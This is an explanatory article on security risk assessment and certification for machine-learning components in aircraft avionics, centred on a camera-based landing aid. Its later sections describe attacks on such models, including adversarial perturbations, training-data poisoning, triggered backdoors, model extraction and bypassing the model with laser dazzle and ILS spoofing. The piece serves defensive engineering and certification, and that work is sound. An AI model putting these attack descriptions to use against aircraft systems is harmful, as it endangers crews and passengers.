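# Security threat analysis and zero-trust design for machine learning in aircraft avionics

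## Avionics and onboard machine learning

Avionics are the electronic systems that an aircraft uses to fly, navigate, communicate and inform its crew. In machine learning, an algorithm sets the details of a function from examples, instead of a programmer writing them out as rules. Aircraft makers want it mainly for tasks that are hard to write rules for, such as finding a runway in a camera image. With machine learning on board, attackers can target the training data, the file of learned numbers and often a sensor whose input other people can alter, as well as the software and networks found in any modern aircraft. Security engineers respond with threat analysis, the study of who could reach these targets and how that would affect safety, and with zero-trust designs, in which a component's place in the network is never a reason to trust it. They must then convince an authority, usually the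 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), that the protections work.

### Computers, partitions and data buses

*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) divides avionics engineering into three levels: the function, such as navigation; the systems that perform it; and the software and hardware items inside each system. In older aircraft, each system had its own box of electronics. Newer designs use integrated modular avionics, in which a few shared computers run the software of many systems.

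Partitions keep these programs apart. Each partition is a part of the shared computer whose memory and processor time are closed to other software. Under ARINC 653, the usual standard, the operating system gives each partition a fixed region of memory and fixed windows in a repeating schedule. If the schedule repeats every 100 milliseconds and a vision program is allotted 30 of them, the operating system stops it when that time is up, even if it hasn't finished, and the next program starts on time. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes ADIMA, a small machine-learning system built for a platform of this type. ADIMA identifies devices plugged into the computer, such as an LED lamp, from the way current and voltage vary together.

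Data buses carry messages between avionics units, and four types are common. On ARINC 429, found in most airliners, a single transmitter sends 32-bit words to as many as 20 receivers at 12.5 or 100 kilobits per second. Eight of the bits label the quantity, such as altitude, and one is a parity bit. MIL-STD-1553, the military bus, runs at one megabit per second, and a central controller determines which unit may transmit. CAN came from the car industry. All its units share one pair of wires, and when two start transmitting together, the message with the lower identifier goes first. AFDX (ARINC 664 Part 7) is a form of switched Ethernet for large aircraft. Designers define "virtual links" in advance, each with one sender, a fixed route, a maximum message size and a minimum gap between messages. A link that allows 500 bytes every 8 milliseconds cannot carry more than 500 kilobits per second,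 because the switches drop the excess.

The designers of all four standards worried about noise and broken wires. Parity bits and checksums let a receiver detect a corrupted message, but the basic standards give it no way to check who sent it.

### Three networks in one aircraft

Aircraft designers divide onboard networks into three domains. The aircraft control domain contains flight controls, navigation and cockpit displays. The airline information services domain provides the airline and its crew with electronic documents, maintenance records and cabin systems. The passenger domain contains seat screens and Wi-Fi, and passengers connect their own phones and laptops to it.

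Data routinely flows out of the control domain. For example, the moving map on a seat screen uses the aircraft's position. Designers restrict data flowing into the domain with filtering gateways or one-way hardware, but inward paths still exist because they save operators time. AviationPros' *Universal Avionics Receives EASA Certification for Connected FMS Upgrade* describes a cockpit Wi-Fi access point that links an iPad to the flight management system, the computer that holds the route, so pilots can change the flight plan on the ground and in the air.

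### A camera-based landing aid

Automatic landing is decades old and does not need machine learning. It normally relies on radio beams from the airport (the instrument landing system, ILS) or on satellite positions. The Pilatus PC-12 PRO's emergency autoland function, now certified by the FAA and EASA, uses weather, aircraft status and navigation data to select an airport and a route (AVweb, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). A camera would add a source of position data that depends on neither ground equipment nor satellites. Airbus (2026) presents a research system with this aim, the Vision Landing Application, for airports that lack advanced ground infrastructure.

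A typical aid of this sort works in five stages:

1. A forward-facing camera takes perhaps 20 images a second and sends them over a video link.
2. Preprocessing software corrects lens distortion, crops each image and scales the pixel values to the range that the network expects.
3. A neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions with learned weights, estimates the aircraft's position relative to the runway. (In some designs the network only locates the runway's corners, and ordinary geometry does the rest.)
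4. Post-processing software smooths the estimates over several images, discards impossible jumps and works out how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path.
5. A cockpit display shows the result to the crew.

Some arithmetic shows how much hangs on the network's numbers. If *d* is the distance to the touchdown point and *h* the height above it, the vertical deviation from a standard three-degree approach is

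deviation = arctan(*h* / *d*) − 3°

Two kilometres out, an aircraft exactly on the path is about 105 metres up. If the network's estimate is 10 metres too high, the display shows the aircraft 0.29° above the path, which is roughly two-fifths of the full scale of a conventional glideslope pointer. A pilot who follows the display then descends too low. At 500 metres, the same error exceeds the pointer's full scale.

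In its basic form the aid is only advisory, and the crew still have their other instruments and the view through the windscreen. AIN (2024) reports that EASA used a system of this type from the Swiss company Daedalean as a worked example for its Level 1A, in which the human keeps full authority. A second version would feed the same position to the autopilot.

Stages two to four together form the machine-learning constituent. The term comes from *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a development standard that the industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting. The standard defines a constituent as one or more models plus the data processing they need to run, in hardware or software, treated as one unit for assurance. The camera and the display are outside it. Including the data processing is sensible, because a wrong scaling constant in preprocessing can ruin the output as thoroughly as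 a wrong weight. A constituent may span several items, with preprocessing in one program and the network on a separate chip, or it may sit inside a single item next to conventional code. The standard is due for publication on 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page.

### How a model reaches the aircraft

Developers cannot describe every way a runway may look in all weather and with every lens imperfection, so they use millions of images in place of part of the written requirements, as Vidot and colleagues explain. They do write down the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model must work. For the landing aid, that might be daylight, visibility above three kilometres, and paved runways within certain widths. A gap in the data inside that range is in effect a gap in the specification. Collecting the data is expensive. In *Certifying the Future* (Evans,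 2025), the head of the avionics firm uAvionix recalls that more than 17,000 airborne encounters were flown to train a system that spots other aircraft.

Developers then label each image with the correct output. For the landing aid, this is the camera's true position, which a precise satellite receiver can record during the flight. Developers remove bad samples and split the rest into training, validation and test sets.

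Bello, Geißler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards certifiable AI in aviation*, describe the training loop. The computer passes batches of images through the network, measures the error with a loss function *L*, and nudges each weight *w* in the direction that reduces it:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η sets the size of the step. After each full pass through the training set, developers check the network on the validation set, to catch one that has memorised its examples. The test set, which played no part in training, comes last.

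Developers then freeze the weights, and usually have to shrink the network because weight, power and heat are limited on an aircraft. A Daedalean executive told Vertical that the company's system weighs about 4.5 kilograms with its camera and draws 200 watts. Pruning removes connections that contribute little. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts a network of ten million weights from 40 megabytes to 10, but rounds every weight. Bello and colleagues warn that any change to the frozen network reopens its whole qualification.

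Engineers then re-implement the model for the aircraft's computer, because training runs on powerful machines with software that often does not suit safety-critical equipment. This conversion can introduce small differences in output. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA expects developers to document every such transformation and show that it does not degrade the model. Developers need the integrated system for this comparison, because checks on the separate items are not enough. Slides from Acubed (2025), an Airbus innovation centre, show real-time tests of vision-based landing on a cluster of embedded computers and in a flight laboratory with hardware in the loop.

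The manufacturer packages the result as a loadable software part, with a part number and checksums, and a maintenance technician transfers it with a data loader, which may be a portable device or a server on board. The model does not keep learning in flight, and Kyle Ford of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace told the panel in Evans's report, "Same input, same output every time." This consistency helps testers, but it also helps an attacker who has a copy of the model. The attacker can take time on the ground to find a harmful input and expect the aircraft's copy to respond to it in the same way.

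### Severity and design assurance levels

How much protection any of this deserves depends on what happens when it goes wrong. Safety engineers rate each failure condition by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and the rating sets two things: a limit on how often the condition may occur, and a design assurance level (DAL), the rigour that developers must apply. The usual values for large aeroplanes are these:

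| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in crew workload | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin | 10⁻³ (reference value) | D |
| No safety effect | None | None | E |

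The strictest figure, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition, comes from an old accident record. FAA and EASA guidance starts from about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of them due to system failures. That gives 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together, which the guidance divides equally among an assumed hundred catastrophic failure conditions. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would experience a given condition about once in 330 years.

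Failure probabilities suit parts that wear out. Software does not wear out, and its mistakes are present from the start, so the DAL replaces the failure rate. The software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. A neural network fits neither scheme well, because it has a measurable error rate even when its developers have done everything right. If the landing aid processes 20 images a second and is badly wrong on one in a thousand, it will get three or four of the 3,600 images in a three-minute approach badly wrong. Vision networks alone do not come near the per-image accuracy needed for a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the system around the network has to provide the remaining reliability.

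The severity of a failure depends on how the technology is used. Luettig and colleagues assign the ADIMA functions to DAL D for cabin lighting and DAL A for emergency lighting. If ADIMA detects no lamps, the cabin lights stay off with no safety effect, but the loss of all emergency lighting is hazardous; if it mistakes another device for a lamp and powers it, the possible fire is catastrophic. Severity also differs between the two versions of the landing aid. A blank advisory display is probably minor. A wrong but believable display might rate as major, since the crew has to notice the conflict with other instruments, and that would call for DAL C. If an autopilot receives the same wrong position close to the ground in cloud, the effect may be catastrophic, which means DAL A, a level that EASA does not yet accept for machine learning.

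### Accidental failure and deliberate attack

All the figures above are based on the assumption that failures are accidental. Regulators call a deliberate electronic attack that could affect safety an intentional unauthorised electronic interaction (IUEI). The term covers malware, forged data and misuse of system interfaces, but not physical attacks. It is hard to apply to a camera, because a person can alter what the camera records without touching any electronics.

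An accidental fault and a deliberate attack may have the same effect on the aircraft. A mislabelled training image does the same damage whether a tired annotator or a saboteur supplied the label. However, the likelihood of a fault and of an attack must be assessed differently. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. An attacker who gets the same altered model loaded into both can make them fail together at a time of the attacker's choosing, and multiplying the two failure rates does not give the probability of that. Security assessment therefore keeps the severity scale but replaces the failure rate with a judgement of how hard the attack would be.

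### What is flying in late 2026

EASA (2026) describes AI as moving from research into practical aviation use. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, published by Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that AI already supports many airline operations, though safety-critical roles still face certification hurdles. Luettig and colleagues' 2024 statement that commercial aircraft carried no AI components, even in entertainment systems, is still repeated but is out of date.

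In the clearest case of regulatory acceptance in the cockpit, Collins Aerospace replaced a computationally heavy calculation with a compact neural network that recommends a cruising level to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has approved an issue paper on how to show that this low-criticality (DAL D) function complies with the rules. The paper provides an agreed route to approval, but it isn't evidence that airlines are using the function.

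Traffic detection looked likely to be the first certified use of machine learning in the cockpit. Daedalean and the avionics maker Avidyne developed PilotEye, which uses cameras and a neural network to find other aircraft, and Aerospace Testing International reports hundreds of hours of flight tests. But the expected certification dates have slipped. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* later reported that EASA's AI programme manager said an AI-based traffic detection system would "potentially" be certified early in 2026. EASA's September 2026 account of its AI work names no approved airborne product, so it seems safest to treat such systems as close to approval but not yet approved.

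Vision-based landing is less mature. Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics* reports that the FAA and Daedalean have flight-tested neural-network runway guidance. Airbus has worked on the problem since 2018 and plans a fully automated gate-to-gate flight on an A350 test aircraft, but calls its landing application "far from commercial certification". Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, uses machine learning in its autonomy software for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Its engineers have demonstrated an aircraft that stopped by itself for an object on a taxiway. Cockpit decision aids are also at the demonstration stage. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes one that was among ten finalists at an EASA conference in September. Dassault has flown two AI cockpit algorithms on the Rafale fighter, and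 AirPro News' *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter* (2026) links them to a version of the aircraft due in the 2030s.

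## Carrying out the airworthiness security risk assessment

In an airworthiness security risk assessment, a manufacturer works out how an attacker could make an aircraft unsafe and whether the design makes this hard enough. Two industry standards cover the work. DO-326B sets out the process and the evidence that an authority will expect, and DO-356A gives methods for the individual steps. Their European equivalents, ED-202B and ED-203A, are identical apart from the document numbers, as Lomas explains in *Pen testing avionics under ED-203a* (2025).

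### The legal duty

In Europe the duty comes from CS 25.1319, which EASA added to its specifications for large aeroplanes in July 2020. Applicants must protect equipment, systems and networks from any IUEI that could harm safety, by showing that they have identified, assessed and, where necessary, mitigated the risks. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) describes one acceptable way to comply. Applicants may use another method if they persuade EASA that it meets the same requirement.

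EUROCAE replaced ED-202A with ED-202B in October 2024, but *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (Papageorgiou, 2026) still lists ED-202A as the edition that AMC 20-42 recognises. A team that wants to use the new edition should settle this with EASA at the start, which is unlikely to be difficult. EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024) lists better discussions of the process and of how to analyse design changes, along with a new questionnaire for that analysis. The American trade association AIA (2022) had found that the old change analysis did not fit companies' existing procedures for systems, software and hardware.

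The United States has no equivalent rule yet. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (August 2024) proposed one, also numbered 25.1319. Applicants would have to identify and assess the security risks from all IUEI, mitigate them as necessary, and write the instructions that operators need to keep the protections working. The FAA would apply similar rules to engines and propellers but, unlike EASA, not to small aeroplanes or helicopters.

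AIA expected the final rule before the first quarter of 2026. On 1 June, Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) reported that the FAA had not yet sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval. In July, *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, still discussed what would follow "if finalized". As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a final rule.

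The FAA meanwhile relies on special conditions, which are rules written for one particular design. It began with the Boeing 787 and issued 68 sets on cybersecurity between 2013 and 2022, each of which took its staff about 170 hours. Three sets from June 2026 concern changes by the avionics maker Honeywell:

- **Boeing 757-200, 1 June.** Honeywell is connecting electronics that used to be isolated to airline networks, wireless devices, satellite links and pilots' tablets. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026) require protection from unauthorised access from outside the aircraft, including access that maintenance work might open up. Honeywell must also assess the threats, implement effective protection and give operators procedures to maintain it.
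- **Falcon 900EX, 18 June, external access.** These conditions cover the jet's new links to the internet and to wireless devices, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* (2026).
- **Falcon 900EX, 18 June, internal access.** The US Department of Transportation describes a wired and wireless network on board that hosts applications and gives people inside the aircraft a way to reach its electronics. Honeywell must isolate or protect the aircraft's systems from them, and prevent both malicious and accidental changes to anything needed for safe flight.

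These texts are short, and Chemical Facility Security News describes the 757 conditions as less extensive than the proposed rule. This is partly because the FAA puts the technical detail in a separate document on the means of compliance. The landing aid's developers would do much the same assessment under either system. According to GAO, the applicant submits a risk assessment for the special condition, FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture, and the applicant must mitigate any risk to the FAA's satisfaction before certification.

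### Difficulty in place of probability

One reason why failure rates do not suit deliberate attacks is the lack of data. GAO knows of no reported successful cyberattack on avionics, and a clean record supports a much weaker claim than one might hope. Suppose a fleet has flown 100 million hours without a successful attack. With no events in *n* hours, the 95% upper limit on a constant rate is about 3/*n*, which here is

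3 / 10⁸ = 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

This is thirty times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The figure holds only if attacks arrive at a steady rate, but the rate may jump when somebody publishes a working attack method.

Timing is another problem. Imagine a random fault that makes the landing aid misleading once in 100,000 hours, and that does harm only if it begins in the last 30 seconds of a one-hour flight, because the crew would notice it earlier. A safety engineer can count just those seconds:

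10⁻⁵ × 30 / 3,600 ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

That is within the limit for a hazardous failure. But an attacker who can trigger the fault will do so in those 30 seconds, which removes the factor of 120 that made the design acceptable. If engineers close one attack path, the attacker tries the next easiest, so the aircraft's safety depends on the easiest path left open rather than on an average over all of them.

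The scope text of DO-356, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, states that existing safety processes "have not had to consider intentional disruption". AMC 20-42 uses the "potentiality to attack", or its inverse, the difficulty of attacking, instead of a failure rate. The FAA's proposal still uses the term "likelihood of exploitation", but its draft guidance refers applicants to the same industry standards.

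DO-356A turns difficulty into a level of threat. Lomas, who writes for a security testing firm, describes three things that the assessor scores along each attack path:

- **Preparation means:** whether public information is enough or the attacker needs inside knowledge.
- **Window of opportunity:** whether the attack can happen at any time or only in certain phases of flight.
- **Execution means:** whether a layperson with ordinary tools could do it, or only an expert with custom equipment.

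The result is a protection score from 0 (none) to 30 (very high). A high score means a low level of threat.

These numbers are expert judgements, not measurements. A path that scores 20 is not twice as hard as one that scores 10, and two competent teams may disagree by several points. Scores also become outdated as attackers' tools improve. The method is useful because the team has to write down a reason for each number, so the authority's engineers can dispute specific reasons.

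### The plan and the documents

The process runs at two levels. The aircraft manufacturer assesses the whole aircraft, and the developers of each system assess their own part in more detail. The results then go back up, since a weakness in one system may open a path into another. These are the main documents:

| Step | Document |
|---|---|
| Agree the approach with the authority | Plan for Security Aspects of Certification |
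| Define scope, assets and perimeter | Aircraft and System Security Scope Definitions |
| Identify threat conditions and scenarios; make a first estimate of risk | Preliminary Aircraft and System Security Risk Assessments |
| Choose security measures and their SALs | Aircraft and System Security Architecture and Measures |
| Check that the measures work | Aircraft and System Security Verification |
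| Reassess the remaining risk | Aircraft and System Security Risk Assessments |
| Pass on what others must do | System Security Integrator Guidance; Aircraft Security Operator Guidance |
| Report the outcome | Summary of the plan |

The document names come from the 2014 edition, DO-326A. None of the changes EUROCAE lists for the new edition concerns the set of documents, so the names should still apply. Companies often combine several of the documents in one file.

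The plan records which editions of the standards apply, who assesses which system, and what combinations of severity and threat the authority will accept. For the landing aid, it should also name the team that will assess false markings painted near a runway to mislead the camera. Such markings fall outside the definition of IUEI, so the security team might leave them out, while the safety team might leave them out because they are deliberate. The markings could then go unassessed.

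On 28 July 2026, EUROCAE published ER-042, which is identical to RTCA's RR-003, to help teams apply the standards. According to EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2026), it clarifies the guidance in DO-356A, answers common industry questions about using DO-326B and DO-356A in aircraft programmes, and includes discussion papers on the more complex topics. Covering both standards in one document is useful because they are now at different editions and most teams will use them together. Applicants must still show compliance with the standards themselves, because ER-042 only explains them.

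### Scope, assets and perimeter

The scope definition lists what needs protection and how an attacker could reach it. *Security Scope*, documentation from the engineering software maker No Magic, defines assets as the logical and physical resources that contribute to the aircraft's airworthiness. The landing aid's assets include the weights file, the lens and scaling constants used in preprocessing, the video link, the configuration of the partition that runs the network, and the position messages sent to the display or autopilot.

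The security perimeter is the boundary between what the team controls and the environment outside it. The team has to write down its assumptions about everything outside, for example that the airline controls who can use the data loader. The FAA's proposal includes a useful checklist of ways in: loadable software, maintenance laptops, airport gate networks, the internet, wireless sensors, mobile networks, USB devices, satellite communications, portable devices and satellite navigation data. Several apply to the landing aid even though its camera has no network connection.

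A common error is to draw the security perimeter only around the equipment being built, in this case the vision computer. This leaves out the data loader, the airline's file server and the manufacturer's build machines, so a serious attack path through them becomes one line in a list of assumptions. The training data is even further removed, but an attacker's changes to it can reach the aircraft through a properly approved file. The FAA would require applicants to consider systems "separately and in relation to other systems" because an attack can spread from one to the next.

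Systems with little effect on safety can create the same problem. DO-356A is mandatory only for threat conditions rated major or above, but Lomas points out that the assessor must calculate every possible pivot through each node. A cabin system that could never endanger the aircraft by itself may still give an attacker a route to one that could. Physical ports can also be a risk. National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the FAA ordered locks on the network interfaces of certain Bombardier aircraft to prevent unauthorised access. Canada's aviation authority had judged the existing arrangement an unsafe condition.

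Supplier assumptions cause errors that are harder to see. Under AMC 20-42, separately approved equipment may come with security measures and SALs already assigned, and the aircraft's designer can take credit for them, depending on the assessment of the whole aircraft. The FAA's *TSO Cybersecurity* warns that connected equipment can introduce vulnerabilities when installed in an aircraft. For example, the supplier of the vision computer might assume that only a technician on the ground can reach its maintenance port, while the installer connects the port to the network behind the cockpit Wi-Fi. Both companies would have done what their own documents require, but the port would be open in flight. To prevent this, the aircraft team matches each assumption in the supplier's integrator guidance to evidence from the actual installation.

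### One threat condition, two severities

The team next lists the harmful states that an attack could cause. This example covers only one, *undetected misleading position near the ground*. Here it means that the aid overstates the aircraft's height by at least 10 metres, without warning, when the aircraft is below 60 metres.

A 10-metre error is large 500 metres from touchdown, where an aircraft on a three-degree path should be about 26 metres up. If the aid reads 10 metres too high and the aircraft descends to correct for it, the aircraft ends up at 16 metres. At an approach speed of 70 metres per second, it is sinking at about 3.7 metres per second, so it will reach the ground in a little over four seconds, well short of the touchdown point.

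The team might still rate the condition as major in the advisory version. In the autopilot version it should rate the condition as catastrophic, because the aircraft makes the correction by itself and four seconds is too short for a crew to notice, work out what is wrong and climb away.

The major rating depends on the crew noticing that their other instruments disagree with the landing aid. A safety assessor considers random failures, in which those instruments are very probably fine, but a security assessor must also consider that they may share a display computer or data bus with the landing aid and that an attacker may have altered them to agree with it. If one attack path reaches both, the team can no longer rely on the crew's cross-check, and the advisory version may need a higher rating.

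### A threat scenario and its score

A threat scenario describes how an attacker reaches the threat condition. One plausible scenario for the landing aid goes as follows:

1. The attacker steals a password and enters the airline server that stores loadable software.
2. The attacker replaces the model file with a version that overstates height when the runway fills most of the image, and recalculates the checksum.
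3. A technician loads the file overnight. The aircraft computes the checksum, which matches, and accepts the file.
4. The aid behaves normally until a later approach, when the aircraft descends below 60 metres.

A full assessment would contain many more attack paths, each scored separately. For example, an attacker might alter the camera's calibration through a pilot's tablet, or forge position messages after the network has produced its output.

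The score for window of opportunity should reflect the time the attacker has to act, which is easy to confuse with the short landing phase when the harm happens. Here, the attacker acts while the file is on the server, perhaps for weeks, and the altered model then needs no further intervention to cause harm during landing. This path therefore earns few points.

The team then compares the score with what the severity demands. Wind River's *A Security Strategy for Avionics Systems* refers to a risk acceptability matrix in DO-356A for this purpose. The values below are illustrative and do not come from the standard:

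| Severity | Highest acceptable level of threat | Protection score needed (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | High | 7 |
| Major | Moderate | 13 |
| Hazardous | Low | 19 |
| Catastrophic | Extremely low | 25 |

Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the type of aircraft. For example, EASA says a major threat condition may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter. This is a good reason to agree on the matrix in the plan, before anyone knows which designs will not meet it.

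If a risk is acceptable, the team documents why and writes the procedures that will keep it acceptable. If it isn't, the team adds protection, measures how well it works and assesses the risk again. The next table compares three designs against the altered model file. The scores are again illustrative and assume that each of the three factors can earn up to 10 points.

| Design | Preparation | Window | Execution | Total | Advisory (needs 13) | Autopilot (needs 25) |
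|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum only | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Digital signature checked on board | 8 | 5 | 7 | 20 | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Signature plus an independent height check | 9 | 8 | 9 | 26 | Acceptable | Acceptable |

A checksum scores almost nothing because anyone who can change the file can recalculate it. A digital signature requires a secret key that the manufacturer holds, so the attacker must steal the key or get into the signing process. The signature is enough for the advisory version. For the autopilot version, the team adds a runtime monitor that compares the aid's height with the radio altimeter's and stops the autopilot from using the aid if they disagree. The attacker must then also defeat the monitor or spoof the altimeter during the approach, so the window score rises.

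### Security measures and their assurance levels

The protection score describes how hard a measure is to defeat if it works as intended. The security assurance level (SAL) reflects how much confidence the developers have established that it does. A signature scheme may be mathematically excellent, but a checking program that accepts any file with an empty signature field protects nothing. SALs run from 0 to 3, and each level brings specific objectives from DO-356A that the developers must meet. The team assigns a SAL to each measure, so one asset may depend on several measures with different levels. For the signature check, the team might choose SAL 2 in the advisory version and SAL 3 in the autopilot version. (These are illustrative too.)

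The signature check also needs a DAL, and neither the DAL nor the SAL can replace the other. The DAL addresses unintentional errors, such as a bug that makes the program reject a good file and leaves the crew without the aid. The SAL addresses attackers who search for an input the programmer overlooked. Ordinary tests may never include that input, so EASA expects analysis, robustness testing, inspections, reviews and, when necessary, tests from an adversary's point of view.

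### Reassessing the remaining risk

Each new measure changes the system, so the team must repeat the assessment. The signature adds an asset, the manufacturer's key, which needs its own protection. It also lets an attacker disable the aid easily, by changing one byte of the file so that the aircraft rejects it. On the ground, this is a nuisance. The height monitor is a more serious concern, because an attacker who forges a disagreement at 20 metres could force the autopilot to drop its guidance when the crew has least time to take over. This new threat condition, *loss of guidance near the ground*, needs its own severity and scenarios. Under AMC 20-42, the applicant repeats the cycle until every remaining risk is acceptable.

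At this stage teams often take credit twice for one barrier, frequently the crew's cross-check. A team first uses the cross-check to lower the advisory version's severity from hazardous to major. Later, someone adds points to the protection score because the attacker "would also have to fool the crew". This reduces the assessed risk twice for the same barrier, so the team must count the cross-check in either the severity or the protection score.

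The same error can be hidden when two protections share a part. The 26 points in the last row of the scoring table are valid only if an attacker has to defeat the signature and the height monitor separately. But the monitor is also loadable software. If the manufacturer signs it with the same key as the model, an attacker who steals that key can replace both files, and the score for this path falls back to about 20, which is too low for the autopilot version. To earn the extra points, the manufacturer could sign the monitor with a different key, held by different people on different machines, or put the monitor in hardware that a data loader can't change.

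## Finding the threats specific to a machine-learning component

A digital signature shows that the manufacturer approved a model file, but not that the model learned the right thing. An attacker who adds altered images to the training set needs neither a signing key nor access to an aircraft, because the manufacturer will unknowingly sign the harmful model and the airline will unknowingly load it. The threat analysis for the landing aid therefore has to start with the training data.

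### Walking the life cycle

The analyst follows the model from the first survey flight to the position message in the cockpit and notes who can change, read or block something at each stage. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2 (2024), the agency's guidance for machine learning that assists or works alongside people, also places threats along the model's life cycle.

For the landing aid, the survey crew and the supplier of the satellite receiver can change the data. The company that stores the images can read them. Someone with a jammer near an airport can block the receiver, which leaves that airport out of the training set. During labelling, an outside contractor may have permission to edit thousands of images. During training, the developers use downloaded software libraries, and possibly a pre-trained network, made by people they have never met. Only a few staff can reach the build machines during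 conversion and packaging, but airline IT staff and maintenance technicians handle the finished file. In flight, anyone who can put an object in the camera's view can change the input.

The search for threats continues after the aircraft enters service. EASA expects applicants to record operational data so that they can check whether their design assumptions still hold. If the developers also train the next version on those recordings, someone without access to their offices can influence it by leaving objects beside a busy runway.

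Read access matters more for a machine-learning component than for conventional avionics software, because an attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which inputs would mislead it without first having to find a bug.

### Attacks on the model

**Evasion.** An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. EASA describes small perturbations that cause large changes in the output. This is possible because an image has so many pixels. Close to a given image, the network's height estimate changes by roughly

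Δ*h* ≈ Σ *g*ᵢ δᵢ

where δᵢ is the change to pixel *i* and *g*ᵢ is the estimate's sensitivity to that pixel. Suppose the image has 250,000 pixels, each with a sensitivity of 0.0001 metres per grey level, some positive and some negative. Random noise of one grey level mostly cancels out and moves the estimate by about 5 centimetres. An attacker who knows the signs can brighten some pixels and darken the others by the same single level, so that every term adds to the error, and the estimate moves by 25 metres. (The figures are illustrative, and the approximation fails for larger changes.) Tests with random noise therefore say little about resistance to attack.

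The attacker needs access to the video link or the preprocessing software to alter individual pixels. Someone outside the aircraft can only change the scene, perhaps with a patterned panel in a field under the approach path. The pattern has to work as the aircraft's distance and angle change. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists patches of this kind, which hide aircraft from cameras, among the threats to air taxis. An evasion attack on the landing aid could produce a false height or make the network miss the runway.

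A **poisoning** attack tampers with training data or a training component to change what the model learns. The attacker needs permission to edit images or labels, or control over something that the developers download. Crude poisoning is inefficient because a network trained to minimise squared error learns the average label for images that it can't tell apart. If an attacker adds 10 metres to the height labels of a fraction *p* of those images, the learned error is about 10*p* metres, so altering one label in ten gives an error of only about one metre.

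Corrupting the source of all the labels is more effective. If someone enters the wrong antenna height in the reference receiver's settings, the same 10-metre error goes into the training, validation and test sets. The network then passes its final test, and every aircraft that uses it receives a false height on every approach.

A **backdoor** is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual arrangement of lights beside the runway. The attacker needs the same access as for poisoning, and must later place the trigger in front of the camera, which lets them choose the airport and the day. Because the trigger distinguishes the altered images from the rest, averaging no longer dilutes their effect. The network can learn the full 10-metre error for images with the trigger and correct heights for all others, so a test set without the trigger won't reveal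 the problem.

In **model extraction**, the attacker obtains a copy of the model, either by reading the file or by reconstructing it from the model's outputs. The file may be easier to get than its owner expects. *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems* (Habler, Bitton and Shabtai, 2022) describes how the security researcher Hugo Teso bought a flight management system and a datalink unit on eBay for his experiments. A second-hand vision computer would contain the landing aid's weights. Extraction does not immediately affect any aircraft, but it lets the attacker prepare an evasion attack in private. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) adds that attackers could reverse-engineer the copy to influence future training.

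An attacker can probe a model by repeatedly feeding it carefully chosen inputs and studying the outputs, which EASA calls an "oracle" attack. EASA warns applicants not to treat this as merely a loss of intellectual property, because the outputs help the attacker design a more harmful attack. Probing an aircraft in flight is impractical, since each approach offers few chances and the attacker can't normally see the output. Probing a unit on a bench is much easier. Measuring the model's sensitivity to each of 250,000 pixels takes two queries per pixel, or about seven hours at 20 images a second. Online services can limit each customer's queries, but that defence is useless against someone who owns the unit.

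**Bypassing the model** means making the system act without it. The Aerospace Industries Association describes attackers who create conditions in which the system never calls the model. Suppose the landing aid switches itself off when the image is too bright, and the autopilot falls back on the ILS. An attacker could dazzle the camera with a laser and transmit a false ILS signal, either by overpowering the real one or by adding a weaker tone that interferes with it. Habler and colleagues list both ILS techniques. The attacker needs a laser and a radio transmitter near the airport, but no knowledge of the network. The aircraft could follow the false signal away from the correct path even though the model works correctly.

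### EASA's three security objectives

Issue 2 of the Concept Paper sets three objectives for the security of machine learning:

- **IS-01:** For each AI-based system or subsystem *and its data sets*, identify the information security risks that affect safety, and address the specific threats that AI introduces.
- **IS-02:** Document how the design will mitigate those risks.
- **IS-03:** Validate and verify that the security controls reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

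The reference to data sets puts the training images in scope, even if the developer drew the security perimeter around only the vision computer.

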